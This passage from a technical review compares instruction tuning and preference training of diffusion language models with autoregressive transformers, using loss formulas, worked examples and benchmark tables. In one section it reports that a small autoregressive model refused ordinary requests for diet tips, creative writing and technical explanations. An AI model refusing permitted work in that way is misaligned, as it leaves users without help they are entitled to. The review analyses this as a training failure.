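| The public datasets | 78.1 | 17.1 | 15.8 |
| The teacher | 80.0 | 17.5 | 16.7 |
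| The hybrid itself | 87.0 | 33.3 | 31.7 |

Replacing the datasets' answers with the teacher's made little difference, while training on the hybrid's own answers nearly doubled its AIME scores. The prompts came partly from public datasets such as OpenThoughts and Dolly, a collection of instructions and answers. The successful version used only the prompts from these datasets, and the teacher provided the standard for a good response.

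After 2 billion tokens of this training, the hybrid scored 92.0 on MATH-500, compared with 96.4 for the original, and matched it at finding information in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. It remained well behind on AIME 2024, scoring 52.5 compared with 73.8, and kept only 87% of the original's performance on common-sense tests. Raje and colleagues used no SFT or preference data, so the result is evidence that a transformer's behaviour can survive a change of architecture, but not that a public dataset can recreate that behaviour.

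## Supervised instruction tuning of diffusion language models

Converted recurrent and hybrid models still generate text from left to right, so developers can train them on instruction records with the ordinary SFT loss. A diffusion language model fills in a whole answer over several rounds and needs a different loss, but it can use the same records and chat template. In two cases, developers tuned both a diffusion model and an autoregressive one on the same open instruction data. The autoregressive model outperformed TESS 2, a diffusion version of Mistral 7B, but the diffusion model did better in a much smaller pair from LumiOpen, a publisher of open models.

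### Training on answers with blanks

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, describe the usual method for LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model that they pretrained from scratch. For a record with prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the training code leaves the prompt visible and draws a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1. It then replaces each answer token with a mask token with probability $t$. The network reads the prompt and the partly masked answer $\tilde y$, and predicts all the masked tokens at once. The loss is

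$$L_{\text{mask}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j\in B}\log p_\theta(y_j\mid x,\tilde y)\Big],$$

where $B$ is the set of masked positions in the answer and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws of the rate and the masks.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the answer has four tokens: "It", "is", "Paris" and a full stop. With $t=0.5$, the code happens to mask "is" and "Paris", and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. The loss for this draw is $(-\log 0.5-\log 0.25)/0.5 = 2.079/0.5$, or about 4.16. (LLaDA's training algorithm also divides by the number of tokens, which gives 1.04.) The two visible tokens add nothing to the loss, but the network can use both to predict the masked ones. An autoregressive model predicting "is" could use only the prompt and "It".

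Dividing by $t$ compensates for the tokens left visible. At a rate of 0.25, the code masks one token in four on average, so the loss on each masked token is multiplied by four. The loss averaged over all draws is an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the answer, while autoregressive SFT computes the exact value in one pass. A single draw can be far from the average, but in SFT the errors largely cancel over many records.

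Masking also changes how much a model learns from each pass over a dataset. The masking rate averages one half, so about half the answer tokens contribute to the loss in any one pass, while an autoregressive model learns from all of them. But each pass masks the answer afresh. A four-token answer has 15 possible sets of masked tokens, while an autoregressive model makes the same four predictions each time. A diffusion model may therefore need more passes over the same data, and gain more from them.

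### Answer length and conversations

An autoregressive model ends its answer by writing an end-of-text token. LLaDA instead starts with a fixed number of blanks, which may be far more than the answer needs. During SFT, Nie and colleagues therefore pad the shorter answers in each batch with end-of-text tokens and treat the padding as part of the answer, so the model learns to fill unused space with it. If a batch contains an Alpaca answer of 65 tokens and a ShareGPT answer of 358 (the average lengths in those datasets), the Alpaca answer gets 293 tokens of padding, which provide about 82% of its training signal.

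This padding caused a failure on GSM8K, a school maths test. The scores below compare three ways of choosing which predictions to keep in each round.

| Which predictions the model keeps | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 52.3 | 72.0 |
| The most confident | 64.7 | 12.9 |
| The most confident, in blocks of 32 tokens from left to right | 64.4 | 73.8 |

After SFT, the model was often most confident about end-of-text tokens, so it filled the answer with them before completing the solution. Generating in blocks fixed this, and the generation length then hardly mattered, with scores between 73.8 and 75.3 for lengths from 256 to 1,024 tokens. Anyone who tested the tuned model with the base model's best settings could have concluded that the instruction data had badly damaged its maths ability.

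Xie, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Dream-Coder 7B* that padding made training less efficient and could make their diffusion model stop generating too early. They shortened each answer during training to the length of another answer picked at random from the batch, which removed much of the padding. During generation, they also lowered the padding token's score by an amount that shrank over time.

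In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) dropped the padding for iLLaDA, the successor to LLaDA. They put a single end-of-text token after each answer, joined all the records into one long text and masked tokens anywhere in it, including in the prompts. The model therefore also learns to predict what users write, which ordinary SFT deliberately leaves out. iLLaDA generates one block at a time and stops when a finished block contains the end-of-text token.

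Conversations with several turns raise another problem for models with attention in both directions. A model restoring the first answer could also read the user's next question, which might give the answer away, as "How big is Paris?" would if the answer were "Paris". LLaDA's developers split a conversation of $n$ turns into $n$ examples, each with the earlier turns as its prompt, and train on one of them at random. This prevents the leak, but the model learns from only one answer per conversation in each pass, whereas an autoregressive model can learn from all of them because each answer depends only on earlier text. Two models can therefore make the same number of passes over ShareGPT and learn from very different amounts of it.

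### TESS 2: one transformer tuned in two ways

Tae, Ivison and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough comparison in *TESS 2*. They tuned one copy of Mistral 7B v0.1 on Tülu 2 in the ordinary way, and adapted another to diffusion before tuning it on the same data. The adaptation used about 45 billion tokens of Dolma 1.7, an open pretraining dataset, and switched the model to bidirectional attention.

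TESS 2 corrupts text with numerical noise rather than masks. It represents each token as a list of scores, one for every entry in the vocabulary, with +5 for the correct token and −5 for all the others. Training adds random noise to these scores, and the network must recover the original tokens. The loss is

$$L_{\text{TESS}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i\log p_\theta(w_i\mid S_t,t)\right],$$

where $w_i$ is the correct token, $S_t$ holds the noisy scores and $t$ is now the noise level. There is no $1/t$ weight. Instruction tuning adds noise only to the answer, as in LLaDA. To generate, the model starts from pure noise and refines the answer over 100 rounds.

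Tae and colleagues trained TESS 2 on Tülu 2 for three passes. They used only single-turn examples, after finding that training on longer conversations helped very little. As a control, they trained the ordinary Mistral on the same amount of Dolma with next-token prediction, then tuned it on Tülu 2. This helps separate the effect of the extra text from that of diffusion.

| Test | Autoregressive | Autoregressive, with extra Dolma training | Diffusion |
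|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 77.1 | 73.6 | 63.1 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 86.0 | 71.4 | 85.4 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 50.4 | 20.5 | 49.3 |
| IFEval (constraints) | 36.8 | 32.0 | 30.5 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 43.3 | 32.2 | 8.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 52.5 | 40.7 | 14.5 |

The diffusion model nearly matched the original autoregressive model on both question-answering tests, but trailed it by 14 points on AlpacaEval and did far worse on reasoning. Judging by the control, the extra text accounts for 11.1 points of the 34.9-point gap on BBH, and the change to diffusion accounts for the other 23.8. On GSM8K, the extra text accounts for 11.8 points and diffusion for 26.2. On IFEval, the extra text accounts for most of the gap, leaving 1.5 points for diffusion.

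This division is rough because something seems to have gone wrong with the control. It scored 28.8 points below the diffusion model on TriviaQA and 14.0 below on SQuAD, although both trained on the same amount of Dolma, so the training text alone can't explain the losses. Perhaps the training settings suited the diffusion version better. If the same problem lowered the control's reasoning scores, the calculation understates how much of the reasoning gap came from diffusion.

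The diffusion model TESS 2 could write fluent solutions that contained basic mistakes. In one GSM8K problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the correct weekly total is 540 metres. TESS 2 multiplied 60 by 3 to get 140 and ended with a weekly total of 11,280 metres. Tae and colleagues also noticed that the model sometimes settled the later part of an answer first, which could be harmful when each step of a calculation depends on the one before.

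Part of the maths gap came from how the model generated its answers. Its GSM8K score kept rising as the number of generation rounds increased to 1,000, but its AlpacaEval score dropped sharply beyond 500 rounds because the answers became repetitive.

More suitable data also helped. The diffusion version scored 66.6 and the autoregressive version 51.2 after tuning on a large set of synthetic problems modelled on GSM8K. Diffusion models can therefore learn school maths, but Tülu 2 may contain too few maths examples for a model that has to learn a new way of producing calculations.

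Instruction data could not replace the adaptation stage. When Tae and colleagues skipped that stage and tuned Mistral directly as a diffusion model on Tülu 2, the result scored 0 on AlpacaEval and 1.1 on GSM8K. They also used Tülu 2 to tune DiffuLlama, a masked diffusion model that others had adapted from Llama. It scored 34.9 on SQuAD but only 0.2 on AlpacaEval, about 63 points below TESS 2. That gap is far larger than the one between TESS 2 and its autoregressive counterpart. The starting model and the adaptation clearly mattered a lot, so neither model's result is typical of diffusion models.

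### The repeat with Tülu 3

Tae and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral v0.3 and the Tülu 3 instruction data, using the same adaptation recipe and settings. The last two columns show the change from the first experiment, calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Autoregressive | Diffusion | Change, autoregressive | Change, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 63.3 | 62.2 | −13.8 | −0.9 |
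| SQuAD | 48.9 | 84.8 | −37.1 | −0.6 |
| TriviaQA | 36.7 | 53.8 | −13.7 | +4.5 |
| IFEval | 62.7 | 54.6 | +25.9 | +24.1 |
| BBH | 38.4 | 10.8 | −4.9 | +2.4 |
| GSM8K | 54.7 | 36.5 | +2.2 | +22.0 |

The IFEval gains were almost the same in both models. The base model and the dataset changed together, but the dataset is the more likely cause because Tülu 3 includes constraint data that trains for this test. This is good evidence for transfer in the second sense, in which the data moves both models' scores in the same direction. The similar gains also suggest that the two models learned about equally well from the constraint data.

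The AlpacaEval scores are more misleading. The diffusion model's score barely moved, and it appears to catch up in chat only because the autoregressive model's score fell by 13.8 points. The autoregressive model also lost 37.1 points on SQuAD, where the scoring penalises extra words. A correct two-word answer given in a ten-word sentence earns only about a third of the marks. Longer answers could therefore explain some of the SQuAD loss, but not the drop on TriviaQA, which accepts a correct answer anywhere in the text.

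On GSM8K, the diffusion model gained ten times as much as the autoregressive one. It had more room to improve, and Tülu 3 contains a lot of maths. BBH scores hardly changed in comparison, and the diffusion model still trailed by 27.6 points. There was no extra-training control this time, so we can't tell how much of that gap came from the adaptation data. Each version was also a single run, and none of the tests measured whether the models refused harmful requests.

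### LumiOpen's small matched pair

A pair of models with 1.7 billion parameters each gave the opposite result. According to LumiOpen's *MDLM-en-1.7b-SFT*, the two models share the same basic architecture, tokenizer, pretraining text and SFT data, which is the English part of Dolci Instruct with the chat records repeated three times. This appears to be a cleaner comparison than TESS 2, because neither model was converted from the other kind.

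| Test | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, whole prompts, strict | 14.0% | 22.2% |
| IFEval, whole prompts, loose | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| IFEval, single instructions, strict | 28.3% | 35.5% |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 31.7% | 45.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 24.3% | 27.3% |
| Ten prompts with human grading, successes | 1 | 5 |

The strict IFEval scores correspond to about 76 and 120 of the 541 prompts, a gap too large to explain by an unlucky choice of prompts. It could reflect variation between training runs, since LumiOpen reports only one model of each kind. In the human test, the autoregressive model refused ordinary requests for diet tips, creative writing and technical explanations, and sometimes repeated itself in a loop. The diffusion model attempted all ten prompts.

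Both models had only 10 billion tokens of pretraining, compared with 12 trillion for iLLaDA. The autoregressive model's ARC-Challenge score is about what guessing among four answers would give. A model with so little knowledge could easily learn the wording of Dolci's refusals without learning when to use them. A better-trained transformer would not necessarily make the same mistake, and Olmo 3's high scores after training on Dolci show that training on the dataset does not necessarily make a model refuse ordinary requests.

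The diffusion model may also have been better before instruction tuning. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text, a skill that comes mostly from pretraining, and the diffusion model led by 13.3 points. LumiOpen published no scores from before SFT, so we can't calculate how much Dolci improved either model. Diffusion models can outperform autoregressive ones after repeated training on a limited amount of text, according to research that Nie and colleagues cite in the iLLaDA paper. If that happened here, the diffusion model's lead might shrink or disappear with normal pretraining.

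The ten-prompt test is weak evidence by itself. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least as large as one success versus five would occur about 14% of the time.

LumiOpen also lists a tuning stage for the diffusion model that it does not mention for the autoregressive one. After 20,000 steps on Dolci, it trained the diffusion model for another 500 steps on 507 synthetic examples, which taught it to respond naturally to greetings, questions about its identity, gibberish and other short inputs. If the autoregressive model did not go through this stage, the diffusion model's direct practice in replying instead of refusing may explain part of the difference in refusals. The stage is less likely to explain the IFEval gap, because short greetings give little practice in following constraints.

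The simplest way to resolve this would be to test the diffusion model's checkpoint from just before those 500 steps, or to give the autoregressive model the same extra training. The test should also include harmful requests, because a model that tries to answer every request may never have learned to refuse.

### Dream 7B and its data

Larger diffusion models have also used open instruction data, but without a transformer tuned on the same records for comparison. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) adapted Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B to masked diffusion with 580 billion tokens of public text and code. They then tuned it for three passes on 1.8 million pairs from Tülu 3 and the data for SmolLM2, a family of small open models. They masked only the answers, as in LLaDA.

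The tuned Dream model scored 62.5 on IFEval, compared with 49.7 for Llama 3 8B, a transformer, and 74.7 for Qwen2.5 7B. Dream's score is 7.9 points higher than TESS 2's score with Tülu 3 (54.6), and the two results suggest that the constraint data works in more than one kind of diffusion model. But Ye and colleagues give no IFEval score for Dream before SFT, and some of its ability may have come from Qwen.

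Dream should be fairly easy to reproduce in principle, because its data sources are public. However, the paper does not specify which records from those sources make up the 1.8 million pairs. The selection could matter a lot for IFEval, where Tülu 3's benefit depends heavily on its synthetic skill data, so a reproduction that scored below 62.5 might have used different records. The same group documented the tuning data for its later programming model, Dream-Coder, more precisely. Xie and colleagues name the public dataset Ling-Coder-SFT as the source of 5 million examples, and they released their preprocessing code.

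### iLLaDA and the gap after instruction tuning

iLLaDA is the strongest evidence that a diffusion model can match a transformer before instruction tuning and fall behind afterwards. The base model averaged 63.9 on eight tests, slightly above Qwen2.5 7B's 63.3. After SFT, iLLaDA averaged 67.1 on seven tests and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 averaged 77.1.

Those averages cover different tests, so they don't show how much each model improved. Five tests appear in both sets: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP. The next table gives the average over these five, calculated from the scores in the iLLaDA paper.

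| Model | Kind | Before instruction tuning | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 48.6 | 55.1 | +6.5 |
| Dream 7B | Diffusion | 60.1 | 60.3 | +0.2 |
| iLLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 60.6 | 68.2 | +7.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Autoregressive | 62.4 | 81.5 | +19.1 |

On the same five tests, iLLaDA trailed Qwen by 1.9 points before instruction tuning and by 13.3 points after it. Dream barely improved on average, although it learned to follow instructions reasonably well. These changes are approximate because testers often prompt base and tuned models differently, but the contrast with Qwen is too large to attribute to prompting alone.

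Nie and colleagues think most of iLLaDA's remaining gap comes from the reinforcement learning that Qwen2.5 received after SFT. This is plausible, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve maths and code performance, as it did for Olmo 3. Qwen was also trained on private instruction data, and iLLaDA's developers do not name the datasets in their 25-billion-token instruction corpus. They acknowledge that they have no fully matched comparison with an autoregressive model.

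Tae and colleagues didn't apply reinforcement learning to either version of Mistral, so it can't explain the reasoning gap in TESS 2. The evidence from Dream-Coder is mixed. It led Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval before post-training, 66.5 to 61.6, but trailed it afterwards, 82.9 to 88.4, even though its post-training included both SFT and reinforcement learning. On the harder LiveCodeBench, however, the finished Dream-Coder was slightly ahead, 21.4 to 19.3. Giving a diffusion model and a transformer the same SFT data and then the same reinforcement learning would be more informative. Researchers have adapted both reinforcement learning and preference training to diffusion models, and LLaDA 1.5 uses the latter.

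Another possibility is that most diffusion models stop SFT too early. iLLaDA trained on its instruction corpus for 12 passes, compared with three for LLaDA, TESS 2 and Dream. Its scores on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-Pro generally improved with more passes, and the researchers stopped at 12 only because they lacked computing power. This fits the idea that each pass masks different tokens and so gives the model new predictions to learn from. A fair comparison may therefore require tuning the number of passes separately for each architecture, even when the data is identical.

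iLLaDA also picked up an unwanted habit from its data. On some hard problems, it repeated phrases such as "Wait, let me check again" and never reached an answer. Nie and colleagues traced this to records that reasoning models had written. As an answer grew longer, they gradually raised the probability of the token that ends the reasoning. The model had learned to imitate the checking without learning when to stop.

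### DiffusionGemma

Google's DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, is a diffusion version of the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. An encoder reads the prompt from left to right, and a decoder then restores the answer in blocks of 256 tokens. Google's model card, *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it*, compares the instruction-tuned versions of DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4.

| Test | DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 |
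|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73.2 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 69.1 | 77.1 |
| BigBench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 47.6 | 64.8 |
| AIME 2026 (maths) | 69.1 | 88.3 |

The gap is smaller in knowledge than in reasoning and maths, as it was for TESS 2, though both Google models are far more capable. But the pair is poor evidence about instruction data. The card describes only the pretraining data and names no instruction dataset, so it is unclear whether the two models trained on the same records. Google also says in its announcement, *DiffusionGemma*, that it prioritised speed, and it recommends the standard Gemma 4 where quality matters most.

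Developers can, however, tune DiffusionGemma on open data. NVIDIA's *dLLM Fine-Tuning* gives a recipe that replaces answer tokens with random words from the vocabulary instead of masks. In the earlier example, the network might receive "It seven Paris cat" and would have to identify the wrong words and predict the right ones. The recipe also trains the encoder to predict the next token of the clean text, so the model learns from each record through both diffusion and autoregression. It uses only the final answer in a conversation. A researcher comparing this model with a LLaDA model tuned on the same dataset would have to account for differences in the noise, the loss and the choice of answers before attributing any difference in behaviour to the architecture.

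## Preference training when a diffusion model cannot compute exact probabilities

DPO needs the log-probabilities of a chosen and a rejected answer, which a diffusion language model can only estimate. It does this by masking parts of each answer at random, and the estimates can be noisy enough to disrupt training. Researchers have found ways to reduce the noise and have improved the diffusion model LLaDA with both private preference data and the open UltraFeedback dataset. None of these experiments included a transformer tuned on the same pairs, so it is unclear whether the data works equally well in both.

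### Exact and estimated log-probabilities

An autoregressive model can compute the exact log-probability of an answer such as "It is Paris." in one pass through the network. Each position attends only to earlier ones, so the network makes the same predictions as it would during generation.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *dTRPO* why this shortcut fails for a diffusion model. If the network is given the finished answer, it can see every token, including the one it should predict. During generation, it predicted "Paris" from a partly blank answer, and which blanks remained depended on the order in which it filled them. Even if it fills only one blank at a time, there are 24 possible orders for a four-token answer and about $2.4\times10^{18}$ for a 20-token answer.

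Suppose a model fills the blanks of a two-token answer in random order. It produces the answer with probability 0.2 if it starts on the left and 0.05 if it starts on the right. The overall probability is the average, 0.125, and its logarithm is −2.08. The evidence lower bound (ELBO) averages the two logarithms instead, which gives −2.30. An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the ELBO is never above the true log-probability. The ELBO is useful because a few random samples give an unbiased estimate of it.

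For a masked diffusion model such as LLaDA, the ELBO is

$$\text{ELBO}_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j\in B}\log p_\theta(y_j\mid x,\tilde y)\Big]\le\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where the average is the SFT loss from the previous section with its sign reversed.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, put the ELBO in place of each log-probability in DPO. The score for a pair then has four ELBO terms:

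$$s=\beta\big[\text{ELBO}_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\text{ELBO}_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)\big]-\beta\big[\text{ELBO}_\theta(y_r\mid x)-\text{ELBO}_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)\big],$$

and the loss is $-\log\sigma(s)$, as before.

They consider the gap between the ELBO and the true log-probability negligible in a well-trained model. This is plausible, because a perfectly consistent model would assign an answer the same probability whatever order it filled the blanks in, and the gap would vanish. However, LLaDA normally keeps its most confident predictions first instead of filling blanks at random, so the ELBO is only a rough guide to how likely the model is to give an answer in use.

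### How random masks distort the loss

In the earlier SFT example, masking "is" and "Paris" gave a loss of 4.16, so the ELBO estimate is −4.16. With the same model and answer, another draw at a masking rate of 0.25 might mask only the full stop. If the network gives the full stop a probability of 0.98, the estimate is $\log(0.98)/0.25$, or −0.08.

Such errors largely cancel in SFT because the loss is an average of the estimates. DPO passes the score through a curved function, so an underestimate raises the loss more than an equally large overestimate lowers it. Suppose the true score is 0.5 and each estimate is equally likely to fall one standard deviation above or below it.

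| Variance of the score | Estimates | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 1 | 1.5 or −0.5 | 0.201 or 0.974 | 0.588 |
| 44 | 7.13 or −6.13 | 0.001 or 6.135 | 3.07 |

The noise also changes how much the model learns from each pair. DPO weights a pair's update by $\sigma(-s)$, which is 0.378 at the true score. With a variance of 44, the weight is either 0.998 or 0.001. The model is therefore updated as if it had either got the pair badly wrong or already learned it, depending on which tokens the code happened to mask.

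Zhu and colleagues proved that the average error in the loss is at most the standard deviation of the score, averaged over pairs. Reducing the noise in the score therefore limits the error.

### LLaDA 1.5's three remedies

The simplest way to reduce the variance of each ELBO estimate is to average several masked samples. For a given model and pair, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples. LLaDA 1.5 uses eight, so preference training takes about eight times as much compute as it would with one, though Zhu and colleagues put the total at less than 0.5% of pretraining compute.

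It also helps to spread the samples over different masking rates, or timesteps. With a budget of four samples, the code could draw one rate and mask the answer four times, or draw four rates and mask the answer once at each. If $n$ is the number of samples and $n_t$ is the number of rates, the variance of an ELBO estimate is

$$\frac{A}{n_t}+\frac{C}{n},$$

where $A$ is the variance between rates and $C$ is the average variance between masks at the same rate. For a fixed $n$, the variance is lowest when every sample has its own rate, so LLaDA 1.5 uses one mask per timestep.

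The last remedy is to use the same masks for the model and the reference. Suppose the model's ELBO estimate is −4.16 with one set of masks and −0.08 with another, while the reference's estimates for the same two sets are −4.30 and −0.09. Shared masks give a difference of 0.14 or 0.01, while separate masks could give 4.22 (−0.08 minus −4.30) or −4.07 (−4.16 minus −0.09). Sharing works because the model starts as a copy of the reference, so both tend to assign low probability to the same masked tokens.

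### Results and ablations

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA 8B Instruct for one pass over 350,000 preference pairs to produce LLaDA 1.5. They also trained versions with fewer samples or different masks. Every version in the table except the last uses the same masks as the reference model. In Arena-Hard, a judge model compares each version's answers to difficult user requests with a baseline model's answers.

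| Preference training | Variance of the score | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LLaDA) | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 62.2 | 10.0 |
| 1 sample | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 63.9 | 13.5 |
| 4 samples, one masking rate | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 64.8 | 13.8 |
| 4 samples, two rates | 4.7 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 66.2 | 13.4 |
| 4 samples, four rates | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 66.1 | 13.9 |
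| 8 samples, eight rates (LLaDA 1.5) | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 66.2 | 14.3 |
| 4 samples, four rates, separate masks | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 65.8 | 15.6 |

LLaDA 1.5 gained 4.0 points on IFEval and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. It also gained 3.6 on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, but only 0.4 on MATH. Its MT-Bench score rose only slightly, from 7.2 to 7.3.

Lower variance seems to have mattered more for maths and constraint following than for chat. Using a single sample gave 3.5 of the 4.3 points gained on Arena-Hard, but only 1.7 of the 4.0 on IFEval and 1.5 of the 4.7 on GSM8K.

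Variance is only weakly linked to Arena-Hard scores. The version with separate masks scored highest, at 15.6, even though its variance was about 1,000 times that of the otherwise identical version. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate masks may expose the model to more varied patterns in the data. The high score could also be due to chance, since they report only one result for each setting. The same version had the lowest HumanEval score, below the original LLaDA's.

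A score variance of 2,183.7 did surprisingly little damage overall, probably because the DPO loss limits the weight of each pair. That weight, $\sigma(-s)$, cannot exceed 1, however inaccurate the score $s$ is. Separate masks raised the measured variance of the gradient, which determines each update, from 2.5 to only 10.6. This is still below the single-sample version's 13.0. The gradient's variance is therefore a better guide than the score's variance to the harm from noisy estimates.

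The measured score variances should also be treated as approximate. Four samples should reduce a variance of 44.0 to 11, but the measured value was 2.2. The models compared may have differed in other ways, or the measurement may have been noisy.

Zhu and colleagues collected their 350,000 pairs internally. They removed duplicates and low-quality samples, ranked the rest with a reward model and replaced some answers with ones from more advanced language models. LLaDA 1.5 is good evidence that DPO can work in a diffusion model, but it does not test the reuse of open data.

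### A cheaper estimate

LLaDA 1.5 needs 32 passes through a network for every preference pair, because it takes eight samples for each of four ELBOs. Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, reduced this to four with a method called dTRPO. It works because DPO needs only the ratio between the model's probability and the reference's. When both networks fill the same blanks in the same partial answer, the terms for the masking schedule cancel, leaving only the probabilities of the newly filled tokens. If the model gives two new tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the reference gives them 0.5 and 0.4, the ratio for that step is 0.30/0.20, or 1.5.

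For models that write in blocks, the code samples one step from each block and processes them all in a single pass. It selects tokens much as the model does during generation, filling in the most confident predictions first, about a tenth of a block at a time. The partial answers used in training are therefore closer to those that occur during generation than LLaDA 1.5's randomly masked answers are. On 7-billion-parameter diffusion models, Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to 9.6% on science and maths tasks and 3.0% on instruction following. A method that needs this little compute would make it easier to compare several open preference datasets on the same diffusion model.

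### UltraFeedback on LLaDA

At least two groups have trained LLaDA 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. *Discrete Diffusion Trajectory Alignment via Stepwise Decomposition* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the SDPO method and tests it on a version of UltraFeedback that another group annotated.

SDPO compares answers at one masking level at a time. For each pair, the code masks part of each answer and calculates how much better the model restores the missing tokens than the reference model does. It then applies a DPO-style loss to the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. The model is meant to learn the right preference at every masking level, so each comparison is itself a training target, whereas in LLaDA 1.5 the result at one level is a noisy estimate of a comparison between whole answers.

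Han and colleagues also tested D2-DPO, an earlier adaptation of DPO to diffusion models, and diffu-GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. *Preference-Based Alignment of Discrete Diffusion Models* (Borso, 2025) had tried D2-DPO only on binary sequences, leaving language for future work.

| Test | Original LLaDA | D2-DPO | diffu-GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 | 14.2 |
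| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 6.8 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 8.7 |
| IFEval | 52.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 81.2 |

All three methods improved chat and constraint following, but by quite different amounts. On AlpacaEval 2 with length correction, SDPO gained 3.6 points and D2-DPO 1.5. A weak result with one method is therefore not enough to conclude that the data suits diffusion models poorly. Han and colleagues may also have tuned their own method more carefully than the others.

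Training on UltraFeedback raised the original model's IFEval score by 2.2 points, from 52.9 to 55.1, while training on private data in the LLaDA 1.5 experiment raised it by 4.0 points, from 62.2 to 66.2. The same original model started with different scores, so the testing procedures must have differed and the scores are not comparable across the two experiments. Comparing only the final scores would exaggerate the private data's advantage.

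A rough comparison with a transformer suggests a larger gap in chat. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) reports a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of 41.8 for Llama 3 8B Instruct after ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback-style data. Wang and colleagues, in their work on converted models, reported 22.9 for the same transformer before such training. The transformer seems to have gained about 19 points, five times as much as LLaDA gained with SDPO. But it started from a stronger position, and the name of its dataset, llama3-ultrafeedback, suggests that the pairs were prepared specifically for Llama 3. Data that suited the transformer better could explain much of the difference.

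LumiOpen's small autoregressive and diffusion models would allow a fairer test, since they share most of their training data. Researchers could run DPO on both with the same open pairs, using exact log-probabilities for the autoregressive model and ELBOs for the diffusion model. They could then repeat the autoregressive run with random noise added to its log-probabilities, which would show how much of any gap came from the estimates and how much from the way the models generate text.

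### Training on separate good and bad answers

The other group to use UltraFeedback did not keep its answers in pairs. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, labelled each chosen answer desirable and each rejected one undesirable. They then adapted KTO, a method that learns from such labels, to use ELBOs. For answer $i$, let $r_i$ be the model's ELBO minus the reference's, and let $b$ be the average of these differences in the batch. The loss is

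$$L_i=\lambda_i\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta z_i(r_i-b)\big)\big],$$

where $z_i$ is 1 for a desirable answer and −1 for an undesirable one, and $\lambda_i$ is a weight. If $r_i=3$, $b=2$, $\beta=0.2$ and $\lambda_i=1$, the loss is 0.45 for a desirable answer and 0.55 for an undesirable one. Training therefore raises the probability of good answers relative to the rest of the batch and lowers that of bad ones.

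Jindal and colleagues used the same masks for the model and the reference, and fixed the number of masked tokens in each sample to remove a further source of noise. If the code instead masks each token of a four-token answer with probability 0.5, it masks none of them in one of every 16 draws on average, and the ELBO estimate is then zero however good the model is.

One version of LLaDA was trained on about 61,100 UltraFeedback pairs and another on kto-mix-14k, an open dataset with about 13,500 labelled answers for training. GPT-4o-mini then compared each version's answers to held-out prompts with the original LLaDA's answers. The table gives win rates in percent, with ties split equally.

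| Answers compared with the original LLaDA's | kto-mix-14k | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA after KTO | 65.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 57.2 | 60.3 |
| The dataset's desirable answers | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| The dataset's undesirable answers | 47.3 | 40.0 |

A second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave almost the same win rate for the UltraFeedback version, 62.2%. The tuned model's answers also did about as well as the dataset's chosen answers. However, the win rates are not corrected for length, so longer answers may explain part of the gain.

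The KTO versions' lead over LLaDA 1.5 is weak evidence that the open data was better than the private data. The test prompts came from the same datasets as the KTO training data, which gave those versions an advantage, and the training methods differed too.

Training on UltraFeedback did not noticeably damage LLaDA's other abilities. After KTO, LLaDA's GSM8K score rose from 79.5 to 82.8 and its MMLU score from 63.9 to 64.4, while its HellaSwag score fell from 78.0 to 77.3. SDPO also improved the GSM8K score. Together, the two experiments are fairly good evidence for transfer in the second sense, since preference data built for transformers moved a diffusion model's chat behaviour in the intended direction under two different losses.

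When Jindal and colleagues removed some of the desirable answers from kto-mix-14k, the win rate fell much more than when they removed undesirable ones, even though they adjusted the weights to balance the two groups. If this holds for other datasets, developers adapting open data to diffusion models should worry most about the quality of the desirable answers.

The evidence covers few datasets. A search found no diffusion model whose developers report training it on the Tülu 3 preference pairs or on HelpSteer, NVIDIA's open collection of human-rated answers.

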